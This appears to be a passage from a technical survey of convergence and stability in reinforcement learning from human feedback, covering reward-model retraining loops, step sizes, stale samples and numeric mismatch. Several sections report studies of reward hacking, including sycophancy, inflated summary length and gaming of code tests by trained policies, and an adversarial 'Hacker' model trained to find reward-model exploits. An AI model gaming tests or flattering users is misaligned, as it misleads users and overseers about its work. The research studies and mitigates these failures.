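Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for a loop in which ordinary training exploits the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them. Their simplest simulation replaces text with a list $y$ of 50 numbers. True utility is $10\,e^{-0.3d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from $y$ to the list whose first three numbers are 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model can only predict a linear function $w\cdot y$, and the term $0.1\|y\|^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. Under ordinary training, the 47 numbers that should be 0 grew and true utility dropped.

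Convergence has been proved for an idealised version in which the policy is always at its best response, $y = w/0.2$. Each retraining step then only rescales $w$, so its direction never changes. If the steps are small enough, the process converges to a point beyond the best one in that direction. Ignoring the small weight decay, the length $r$ of $y$ settles where $0.2r^2 = U$. Each direction has such a rest point, and the initial reward model determines which one training reaches.

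These rest points can be very poor. Maximising $F$ would give a utility of 9.96 out of 10. If the reward model starts in exactly the right direction, $r$ settles at 4.99 instead of the ideal 3.46, and utility is only 5.0. With the random error that the simulation gives the initial reward model, utility is typically about 3.9.

More retraining doesn't help, because at the rest point the reward model's prediction is exactly right for the only action in its data. The ideal action isn't a rest point, because to predict 10 there, the linear model would need a slope of 2.9 per unit of length, and the policy's best response to that slope is a length of 14. This result doesn't depend on which learner is faster.

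Neural reward models violate the strong-convexity assumption. In a second simulation, Gauthier and colleagues checked the loss at 81 points along a training run and found directions of downward curvature at every point. Their practical correction replaces the inverse matrix in the full formula with the identity. The resulting gradient pointed mostly in the same direction as the full formula's (average cosine similarity 0.956). But where the loss isn't convex, the full formula may not describe how the reward model would respond to retraining, so this agreement doesn't show that either gradient is right.

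### The experiment with Llama-3.2-1B

Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), on a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated eight short answers to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Each round then added a new preference label for the reward model, which was updated every four rounds. The labels came from a frozen copy of the original Llama and favoured text to which it assigned higher probability.

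FPO adds an estimate of the steering term to each answer's score. One version uses the frozen model's preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrates an answer. The other, called lookahead, infers this from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

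| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the labeller's preferences vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the labeller's preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight because that version had the labeller's preferences for all eight candidates, while ordinary training used them only for the answer it had already selected. Some sample answers from the version with the larger gain are also refusals, which may do well with a judge instructed to penalize confident errors. The lookahead version gives a fairer comparison, but its advantage is small (one-sided $p = 0.029$) and comes from a single training seed. None of the comparisons include the original model, so they don't show that ordinary training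 made the answers worse.

In this experiment, only the reward model's final linear layer was trainable. This makes its loss convex, which fits the theory, but it also limits what the reward model can learn. Collapse is most likely when the reward model is limited.

### When retraining removes exploits

If the reward model can represent true quality exactly and its data cover all possible answers, its best fit is the same for every policy. The steering term is then zero, and retraining only corrects the errors that the policy has been exploiting.

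Gauthier and colleagues' simulations support this. A neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units left the policy far from the best action, but the collapse largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. With the smaller network, keeping all past training data also brought ordinary training close to the optimum, while keeping only the latest 500 samples didn't reliably help. Old data presumably preserve what the reward model has learned about answers the policy no longer gives.

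Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from larger models in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrates, and used those answers to retrain the reward model once. They then trained a new policy with the retrained reward model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The last column refers to the Auditor, a detector that lowers the reward of suspicious answers.

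| Measure | Before reward-based training | PPO, original reward model | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, and nearly half of the increase in gaming. Beigi and colleagues regard retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. They didn't test repeated rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether more retraining would remove the remaining exploits or create new ones.

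Convergence proofs for online RLHF, in which new preference data arrive during training, make assumptions that exclude much of the problem. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) refit the reward model in phases and hold it fixed while the policy trains. They prove guarantees for finding a nearly optimal policy, but they assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Their method also gives the policy a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and collects comparisons using all the policies so far, so the guarantees apply under roughly the conditions in which retraining the reward model should work.

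*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) allows neural networks and accounts for the policy's influence on the data. It reverses Gauthier and colleagues' order, choosing the reward model first and letting the policy respond optimally to it. Its guarantee assumes weak gradient domination, which rules out flat regions far from the optimum. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 3,200 times as much data. The outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts preferences on the policy's outputs, so reaching its global optimum doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the answers people like best.

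### Training an attacker and a detector together

Beigi and colleagues' Auditor learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations, while the Hacker is rewarded for high scores that the Auditor doesn't flag. The two have opposing goals, so they could chase each other in circles. Several parts of the training procedure are there to prevent this:

- For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it gets updates only while the Hacker is fooling it.
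- The Auditor also trains on a store of 1,000 past exploits, so that it doesn't forget old ones.
- The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of the Auditor, covering roughly its last 200 updates.

This arrangement resembles two-timescale training with the Hacker as the fast learner. It is more likely to work than the fast policy in the length example because the Hacker also has a KL penalty toward a fixed model, so its objective has a single best policy for any fixed Auditor.

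The training schedule affected the results. The code-gaming rate of the policy later trained with the Auditor was 18.4% with five Hacker updates per Auditor update, 24.1% with three and 22.2% with ten. It was 25.5% without the initial phase and 25.0% with a store of only 250 exploits. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the Hacker and Auditor cycled under the worse settings. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before training the final policy, and they keep the reward model frozen throughout. The final policy therefore trains against a fixed reward, which rules out this kind of cycle but leaves any exploits that the Auditor missed.

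## How large can the update steps be before training stalls or collapses?

Most classical convergence theorems assume the step size shrinks toward zero over an infinite run. Developers usually keep it constant or lower it on a short schedule, and they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand updates. With a constant step, the run follows the ODE for a while, then tends to fluctuate around a rest point instead of converging to it. If the step is too large, the run can leave the good policies.

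### What a constant step changes

With a constant step $\eta$, a window of ODE time $T$ contains $T/\eta$ updates. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the accumulated noise over the window has variance

$$\frac{T}{\eta}\cdot\eta^2\sigma^2 = \eta T\sigma^2.$$

For $T=10$ and $\sigma=1$, the typical accumulated error is 1 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.1 at a step size of 0.001. By the earlier Grönwall argument, the gap between the run and the ODE goes to zero over any fixed window as the step size shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives this as a theorem for the whole path from time 0 to $T$, so the bound again covers only a limited time.

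A linear example shows what happens later. Let the mean field be $h(x)=-x$ and let the errors be independent with variance 1. Each update turns $x$ into $(1-\eta)x+\eta\xi$, so a variance $v$ that no longer changes must satisfy

$$v = (1-\eta)^2v+\eta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v=\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}.$$

| Step size | Long-run standard deviation | Updates needed to forget 90% of the starting distance |
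|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 22 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 2 or more | Grows without limit | Never |

Reducing the step size below 1 improves accuracy but slows training. Above 1, each update overshoots the rest point, and at 2 it lands as far away on the other side as it started. If the mean field has slope $-a$ at the rest point, the step-size limit is $2/a$, so a sharply curved objective needs smaller steps.

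Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, prove a general version. They assume that a noiseless update brings any two starting points closer by at least a fixed factor. The distribution of the parameters then approaches a unique stationary distribution at a geometric rate. When the step size $\eta$ is small, this stationary distribution is approximately normal, with a spread proportional to $\sqrt\eta$.

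The step size also shifts the centre of that distribution. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) explains that even the average over many iterates generally misses the rest point by an amount proportional to the step size. Wang and colleagues' example $h(x) = -x+\tfrac12(1-\cos x)$ has its rest point at zero. Because $h$ averages zero in the stationary distribution, the mean of $x$ is half the mean of $1-\cos x$, or roughly a quarter of the variance. At a step size of 0.1, the mean of $x$ is about 0.013.

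The same calculation applies near the rest point of the two-answer prompt with a KL penalty, $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$. With one sampled answer per update and no baseline, it predicts that the probability of a right answer fluctuates around 65%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points at $\eta=0.1$ and about 10 at $\eta=1$. This is a local estimate because the prompt's mean field is too flat far from the rest point to satisfy Wang and colleagues' assumption. Without the penalty, the noise dies out as the policy approaches a corner, so the fluctuation doesn't last.

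### The gradient gap

Suk and Duan ask how large a step can be before it lowers the success rate on a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards. Let $J$ be the probability of a right answer, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the averages of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's right and wrong answers. The gradient of $J$ is $J(1-J)$ times the gradient gap, $g^+-g^-$, so the gap needn't vanish when success is very rare or nearly certain.

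Write an update as $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\ell_k w_k$, where $w_k$ has length at most 1. The number $\ell_k$ then measures how far the parameters move, whereas the learning rate multiplies a gradient whose length changes during training. The alignment of the update is

$$\Delta\mu_k = \langle w_k,\ g^+-g^-\rangle.$$

To find the effect on success, let $X$ be the change in an answer's log-probability. The update multiplies the answer's probability by $e^X$. Adding up the right answers and the wrong answers separately gives

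$$\frac{J_{k+1}}{1-J_{k+1}} = \frac{J_k}{1-J_k}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}^+[e^X]}{\mathbb{E}^-[e^X]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}^+$ and $\mathbb{E}^-$ average over the old policy's right and wrong answers.

For a short move, $X$ is close to $\ell_k\langle w_k,\nabla\log\pi\rangle$, and $\log\mathbb{E}[e^X]$ is close to $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The log-odds of success therefore rise by about $\ell_k\Delta\mu_k$. Suppose that $\nabla\log\pi$ never exceeds length $S$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$. The first approximation then costs at most $L\ell_k^2/2$ for each kind of answer. Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds $\log\mathbb{E}[e^X]-\mathbb{E}[X]$ for a bounded $X$, limits the cost of the second. Suk and Duan's result, which has a looser constant than this argument needs, is

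$$\Bigl|\,\Delta\log\tfrac{J}{1-J} - \ell_k\Delta\mu_k\Bigr| \le (L+8S^2)\,\ell_k^2.$$

The gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the possible error grows with the square of that distance. If $\ell_k$ is at most $\Delta\mu_k/(2(L+8S^2))$, the error cancels at most half the gain. Adding up the steps gives the convergence theorem. With $M=\sum_k\ell_k\Delta\mu_k$, the log-odds of success rise by at least $M/2$, so the success rate approaches 100% if $M$ grows without limit. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires a log-odds increase of 4.4, so $M=8.8$ is enough.

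The stagnation theorem uses the same inequality in the other direction. If the aligned movement $M$ and the sum of squared distances both stay bounded, so do the log-odds. A run that starts at 10% and whose log-odds can rise by at most 2 never gets above about 45%. (The theorem's printed bound has the wrong sign in its exponent, but its proof gives the bound used here.) A schedule that cuts the step size too early can stall a run even if every update helps.

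### When aligned updates lower success

Suk and Duan also construct a case in which every update has positive alignment but success still falls to zero. It has one right answer and two wrong ones, with linear features as in the earlier four-answer examples. Apart from a common factor of $S/2$, the features are $(0,1)$ for the right answer and $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ for the wrong ones.

The updates swing the first parameter back and forth. When one wrong answer is slightly more likely than the other, the next update pushes that answer down, which by itself looks like an improvement, but the push is so large that the other wrong answer becomes more likely by the same margin, with no net gain. Each update also slightly lowers the second parameter, and with it the right answer's logit. For $\ell S=0.4$, the first-order formula predicts a gain of 0.0071 in log-odds per update, while the true change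 is a loss of 0.0018. The success rate falls from 33% to 1% in about 2,200 updates.

The loss comes from the next term of the expansion. When logits are linear in the parameters, as here,

$$\Delta\log\frac{J}{1-J} \approx \ell\,\Delta\mu + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\bigl(\text{Var}^+-\text{Var}^-\bigr),$$

where the variances measure how differently the update affects the right answers and how differently it affects the wrong ones. Suk and Duan argue that language models are exposed to this problem, because a prompt has a huge variety of wrong answers and usually few kinds of right ones.

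The updates in this example are about 87° from the gradient, so the paper overstates their alignment when it calls them "perfect update directions". If they followed the gradient exactly, the inequality (with the smaller constant $L+S^2/2$) would guarantee that success rises at every step length the theorem considers. The example does show that positive alignment alone isn't enough to prevent failure. In a real run, other prompts in the batch, sampling noise or the optimiser's rescaling could make an update almost perpendicular to the gradient for a particular prompt.

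### Long answers and high success rates

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so one parameter change can have a larger total effect on a longer answer. Bounding every token's contribution by its worst case would make the squared error grow with the square of the length. Suk and Duan get linear growth for the main part instead. Given the text so far, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages zero under the policy, so the tokens' variances add up as in a random walk. Ignoring constants and the curvature term, their condition is

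$$\ell_k \lesssim \frac{\Delta\mu_k\,(1-J_k)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the typical answer length. For a given alignment, doubling the length halves the safe distance. A token-level version of the failure example shows that this dependence on length is necessary in the worst case. Dividing an answer's gradient by its length, as the original GRPO does, produces the same scaling automatically when answers get longer during training.

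The factor $1-J$ appears because the proof bounds the scatter over all answers, which only weakly limits the scatter among wrong answers when they are rare. GRPO's moves shrink more slowly than $1-J$, in proportion to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The ratio of its actual move to the safe one therefore grows like $\sqrt{J/(1-J)}$. A learning rate that is exactly at the limit when success is 50% is 3 times too large at 90% and about 10 times too large at 99%. REINFORCE doesn't have this problem because its moves shrink like $J(1-J)$.

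Suk and Duan suggest that this could explain why GRPO runs level off below 100%. Their theorem allows such a stall but doesn't prove that it happens. The condition is sufficient for progress, and their failure example doesn't test the factor $1-J$, since success only falls in that example. Once wrong answers are extremely rare, the full condition also stops tightening while GRPO's steps keep shrinking, so a run that gets that far is guaranteed to progress again. On the two-answer prompt, exact GRPO steps never stall, because with only one correct and one wrong answer, both variances are zero.

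### Experiments with step size

Suk and Duan's experiments test the link between accumulated alignment and success more than they test the threshold. In a bandit with one correct answer among 100, exact gradient steps gave the expected S-shaped relation between alignment and success over 10,000 updates. A second bandit had 100 answers and a context of ten numbers in place of a prompt, with parameters shared across contexts. Each update used the gradient for one training context at a step size of 0.1. On 500 other contexts, success either rose quickly or failed to improve, and in some it collapsed toward zero without recovering. Suk and Duan attribute the failures to overshooting. But the experiment used only one step size, so updates in the wrong direction for those contexts could also be the cause.

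They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using four prompts per update and four answers to each:

| Training questions | Updates | Learning rate | Longest answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 3,000 | 0.000005 | 256 tokens |
| DAPO-17k, competition problems | 1,051 | 0.000001 | 2,048 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, competition problems | 733 | 0.000001 | 2,048 tokens |

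On all three data sets, accuracy on held-out questions rose with estimated accumulated alignment roughly as predicted. This is weak support for the prediction because accumulated alignment can only increase during a run, so it would track accuracy in almost any run where accuracy improves. No two runs differed only in learning rate.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, did vary it. Their 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL, operated simple web pages by clicking and typing, and earned a reward of 1 for completing a task. They scored each run on 55 episodes from 11 tasks that the model had already practised in supervised training:

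| Learning rate | KL penalty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward-based training | – | 49.1% |
| 0.000003 | None | 52.7% |
| 0.000005 | None | 49.1% |
| 0.00001 | None | 33.3% |
| 0.00002 | None | 0% |
| 0.00002 | 0.05 | 49.1% |

The small gain at the lowest learning rate is within the noise, but the two losses exceed it. Increasing the rate sevenfold was enough to go from a harmless run to complete collapse. The lowest rate was large enough for the model to learn, since it raised success by 12 to 18 points on ten tasks with more room for improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation can't have caused the collapse, because this version of GRPO omits that step.

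A warmup followed by a cosine schedule also prevented the collapse but brought no credible gain. Larger groups made the model fail sooner at high learning rates, and Gan and colleagues interpret a larger group as a larger effective step. The penalised run in the last row matched the original model on every episode, so the penalty may have worked by preventing almost all change in behaviour.

Training can also collapse late. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a run of Qwen-3 8B on MATH at a constant learning rate. The reward peaked near update 200 and was almost zero by update 280. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' catalogue of failures, lists the same pattern, with a sudden collapse after about 80 stable updates. Both recommend a cosine learning-rate schedule.

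If the safe distance shrinks as success rises, that would explain why a learning rate that works early fails later. But a schedule that lowers the rate also reduces the total ODE time a run covers. The schedule in *Structure Over Scale* raises the rate over the first tenth of training and then lowers it to 15% of its peak, so the run covers only about 57% as much ODE time as it would at a constant peak rate. Some runs may avoid collapse partly because they end before reaching it.

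### Why a bandit tolerates any constant step

*Small steps no more* proves that any constant step works for REINFORCE on a bandit where each answer has its own logit and the updates are sampled gradients. These collapses don't necessarily contradict that theorem, because Suk and Duan's failure example has shared parameters and hand-picked update directions.

Sharing parameters doesn't always remove the guarantee. Lin and colleagues extend the any-step theorem to shared features that meet their condition on directions. The features in the failure example just miss this condition, which requires a positive inner product where theirs is exactly zero. Lengthening the right answer's features by 10% would make that inner product positive, but the same kind of hand-picked updates would still drive success to zero. So the failure depends mainly on the update directions, which in the any-step theorems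 come from the policy's own sampled gradient.

Neither theorem covers neural networks, in which a large step can damage weights that affect every answer. Gan and colleagues found evidence of such damage. At the middle rate, restoring either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers to their original weights raised success on the harder tasks from 11% to 37% or 40%. At the highest rate, restoring any one group of weights barely helped, and the model recovered only when they restored every group.

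The collapsed model produced invalid output, which probably explains why such runs don't recover. In GRPO, the reward provides no gradient when every answer in a group fails. The bandit policy eventually samples the right answer again, but a network that has stopped writing valid answers may take far longer than any training run to produce one. A KL penalty still provides a gradient, which points back toward the original model.

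### How often can PPO reuse a batch?

PPO takes many small steps on one batch of samples, so what matters is how far the policy moves before it samples again. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat it as gradient ascent with a growing error. At the start of a cycle, the samples come from the current policy $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and PPO's direction $g$ is the true gradient. Later steps use the old policy's states and advantages and keep only one of the probability ratios needed for an exact correction. They prove that the error is at most proportional to the distance travelled:

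$$\|\nabla J(\theta)-g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\| \le R\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|.$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward again. Consider first the case without sampling noise, with $C$ cycles of $K$ steps each. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla J$, $\Delta_0$ the initial gap to the best possible reward, and $D$ a bound on the length of $g$. For $\eta$ below $1/L$, the smallest squared gradient during the run is at most

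$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CK}+\frac{\eta^2K^2R^2D^2}{3}.$$

Extra steps reduce the first term because the policy gets further on the same samples, and they increase the second because the samples become outdated. Both terms depend on $\eta$ and $K$ only through the product $\eta K$, which is best at

$$\eta K = \left(\frac{3\Delta_0}{CR^2D^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Halving the step size therefore allows twice as many steps per batch. With eight times as many cycles, the best $\eta K$ is half as large and the bound falls to a quarter of its previous value. Extra steps help most when the step size is well below $1/L$, and they can do harm when it is already ideal. On the objective $-x^2$, for example, a single gradient step of the right size reaches the maximum, so further biased steps could only move away from it.

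In the version with sampling, each pass goes through the batch in $m$ randomly ordered minibatches. The step size must now be below $1/(Lm)$, so that a whole pass uses no more total step size than one full-batch step could. The recommended number of passes is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta m}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{C}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range. With four times as many cycles, half as many passes per batch are best, and the leading term of the bound halves. Two other terms don't shrink with more cycles. One comes from the finite number of samples in each batch and the other from errors in the advantage estimates, which the proof simply assumes stay bounded even though PPO learns its critic during training.

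In Döring and colleagues' proof, tighter clipping reduces the recommended number of passes because clipped samples count as missing from the gradient. Their bound therefore doesn't show that tighter clipping makes training more stable, although they describe PPO's many small clipped updates as an implicit limit on how far the policy moves. They call the constants "huge" and present the result as structural understanding, so it can't be used to set a learning rate for a language model. Like Su and colleagues' result for PPO, it also bounds only the size of a gradient, not the quality of the final policy.

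## What happens when the errors in the updates do not average out?

The ODE method relies on errors that average to zero given everything that came before. If they have a nonzero average $b(\theta)$ instead, that average becomes part of the mean field:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \eta_n\,[\,h(\theta_n)+b(\theta_n)+\xi_{n+1}\,] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot\theta = h(\theta)+b(\theta).$$

A rest point now has to satisfy $h=-b$ instead of $h=0$. The step size multiplies $h$ and $b$ alike, so smaller steps don't help unless $b$ shrinks with them. If $h$ has slope $-a$ near a stable rest point, a small constant bias $b$ moves that point by about $b/a$.

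For the two-answer prompt with a KL penalty ($p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$, $\beta=0.5$), a constant upward push of 0.01 on the logit moves the resting share of right answers from 65% to 67%. It also creates an unstable rest point at 99.6%. Beyond that point, the mean field's downward pull is weaker than the push, so the logit grows without bound. A push above 0.073 exceeds the strongest downward pull, so there is no rest point.

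### Answers from an older policy

Many developers keep their hardware busy by generating answers with a copy of the policy while the trainer updates the original, and they refresh the copy every $S$ updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) split each gradient estimate into the average for fresh answers, a bias from stale answers, and zero-mean noise. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the copy and the original, and therefore to $S\eta$.

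So this bias disappears as the steps shrink. It is also zero wherever the policy stops moving, because the copy then catches up. Staleness therefore leaves the rest points where they were, but it can make them unstable. Suppose the mean field is $-ax$ and every update between two refreshes uses the direction at the last refresh. Then $S$ updates multiply $x$ by $1-S\eta a$, and the run converges only if $S\eta<2/a$. (GRPO's direction also depends on the current policy, so this is a caricature.)

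The same product appeared in experiments by Song and colleagues, who trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly proportional to $1/S$. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. Lowering the learning rate can therefore just postpone a collapse, so a long period of rising reward doesn't show that a configuration is stable. Song and colleagues' explanation requires the bias to reinforce the policy's recent movement, which they assume rather than prove.

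### When sampling and training software disagree

Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Let the training software give the right answer the logit $z$ and probability $p$, and let the sampling software give it the logit $z+e$ and probability $q$. If every answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the average update is

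$$q(1-p) + (1-q)(-p) = q-p \approx e\,p(1-p).$$

This would be zero with matching software. If the sampler never changed, the policy would settle harmlessly at $p=q$. But developers keep copying the trained parameters back into the sampler, so the sampler stays ahead by $e$ and the policy moves toward a corner. For $e=0.01$ and a step size of 0.1, the probability of one answer rises from 50% to 90% in about 13,000 updates, although the reward contains no information about which answer is better.

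Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version. At any point in an answer, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the next token's log-probability in the training software, $R$ is the reward or advantage, and the averages are over the sampler's choices. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the advantages sum to zero over whole answers, but not at each point within them. After a promising beginning the expected advantage is positive, and after a mistake it is negative. The drift therefore survives in GRPO at the very points where there is something to learn.

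*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traced much of the disagreement between training and inference to the BF16 number format. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older format that covers a smaller range. Switching to FP16 made the disagreement over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

Qi and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then got worse. FP16 runs reached 99%. They also point out that users get the sampling software's policy, so even a run that finds the best parameters for the training software may miss the best ones for deployment.

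*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly by using a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. The experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so stale samples and ratio clipping could not have caused the results. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward reached 0.574 around step 280 and then fell to 0.255. With the exact sampler, the reward reached 0.753. In a GRPO run that recomputed old probabilities with the training software, estimates of the KL divergence stayed almost normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so monitoring KL, a common way to detect trouble, can fail to reveal the problem.

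Weighting each sample by $p/q$ would remove the drift exactly, but the ratio can be huge for rare tokens, so practitioners cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average of $s$ under the sampler, a correction they call score centring. This removes the drift but still measures the signal on the sampler's distribution.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared these corrections on Countdown puzzles. One sampler used 8-bit numbers, and the other kept the initial parameters for all 40 updates. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started at 8.2% accuracy and reached 46.5% with fresh, closely matched samples:

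| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two errors change over time. Rounding error stays about the same size, so removing the drift is enough, but the gap to a stale sampler grows with every update, and any error the correction misses carries into the next update. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) likewise recommends keeping both gaps small. It adds that rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network, because a tiny difference can change which parts they select.

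Developers now accept some mismatch and correct for it. *s³* (2026), which trains cooperating language-model agents, generates part of its data with 8-bit parameters and accepts answers up to four updates old. It drops tokens with extreme probability ratios, then uses score centring to remove the resulting bias.

### Clipping the probability ratio

When an answer has a positive advantage, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above about 1.2 times its value under the policy that sampled the batch. When the advantage is negative, it removes the incentive to lower the probability below about 0.8 times that value. Clipping does not affect the first update on a fresh batch. The bound from Döring and colleagues implies that, if the number of updates per batch is fixed, the bias of later updates goes to zero as the step size does.

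Su and colleagues' bound has a separate term for the clipping error, proportional to $\kappa(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the allowed KL divergence within a batch and $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range. Narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises $(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$ from 36 to 121. Tighter clipping can therefore worsen the bound if it doesn't also reduce how far the policy moves, although a larger upper bound need not mean a larger error.

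### Dividing by group spread and answer length

Normalisation changes the mean field at every step size. In the earlier KL example with groups of 16, dividing by each group's standard deviation moved the rest point from 40.5% correct answers to 65%.

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so every token in a long failure receives a small penalty. Suppose a model chooses between two methods of solving a problem. Method A succeeds half the time, with successes of 100 tokens and failures of 1,000. Method B succeeds 60% of the time and always takes 1,000 tokens. If the model uses both equally often, the mean reward is 0.55, and the average length-adjusted advantages are

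$$A:\ \frac{0.5\times0.45}{100}-\frac{0.5\times0.55}{1000}\approx 0.0020, \qquad B:\ \frac{0.6\times0.45-0.4\times0.55}{1000}=0.00005.$$

Method A has the larger advantage at every other mixture, so training converges to Method A even though it fails more often. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a variant of GRPO that omits both divisions.

### Adam follows a different ODE

Most developers train with Adam or AdamW, a version with weight decay. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square. It then moves the parameter by $\eta\,m_i/(\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the average of squares changes slowly, on the same timescale as the parameters, the ODE without weight decay is

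$$\dot\theta_i = \frac{h_i(\theta)}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}, \qquad \dot v_i = c\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]-v_i\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is the sampled gradient and $c$ sets how quickly old squares fade. The parameters still rest only where $h=0$. If $h$ is the gradient of an objective, that objective also still rises, because each velocity has the same sign as the corresponding gradient. But the path changes, and with several rest points a different path can lead to a different one.

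If Adam's memory is short, the rest points move. With no memory, each update keeps only the sign of the gradient. At the rest point of the two-answer prompt with a KL penalty, frequent small upward pushes balance rarer, larger downward ones. When only the signs count, the 65% of pushes that are upward outweigh the 35% that are downward, for an average push of $0.65-0.35=+0.30$, and the logit keeps rising. Larger batches reduce this effect by making the noise more symmetric.

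Adam can also undo the damping that makes REINFORCE safe at any constant step size on a simple bandit. Without a baseline, REINFORCE's updates shrink if the policy keeps sampling one rewarded answer. Adam divides by the recent size of the updates, so that answer's logit keeps climbing quickly and the other answers' probabilities fall roughly exponentially. This lasts until the gradients are about as small as Adam's $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$. A worse answer can therefore keep most of the probability for longer than any real training run lasts.

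The effect of a biased gradient depends more on its consistency than on its size. Song and colleagues approximate a parameter's speed as proportional to $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is its signal-to-noise ratio. A small bias can therefore move a parameter with little noise at nearly full speed. Once the speed levels off, the distance travelled depends on the sum of the learning rates, which is how they explain the $1/\eta$ law for collapse times.

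### Rewards that carry no information

If a coin flip decides each reward, then $J=0$, and *Rate or Fate?* predicts no systematic change. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Training on correct labels raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

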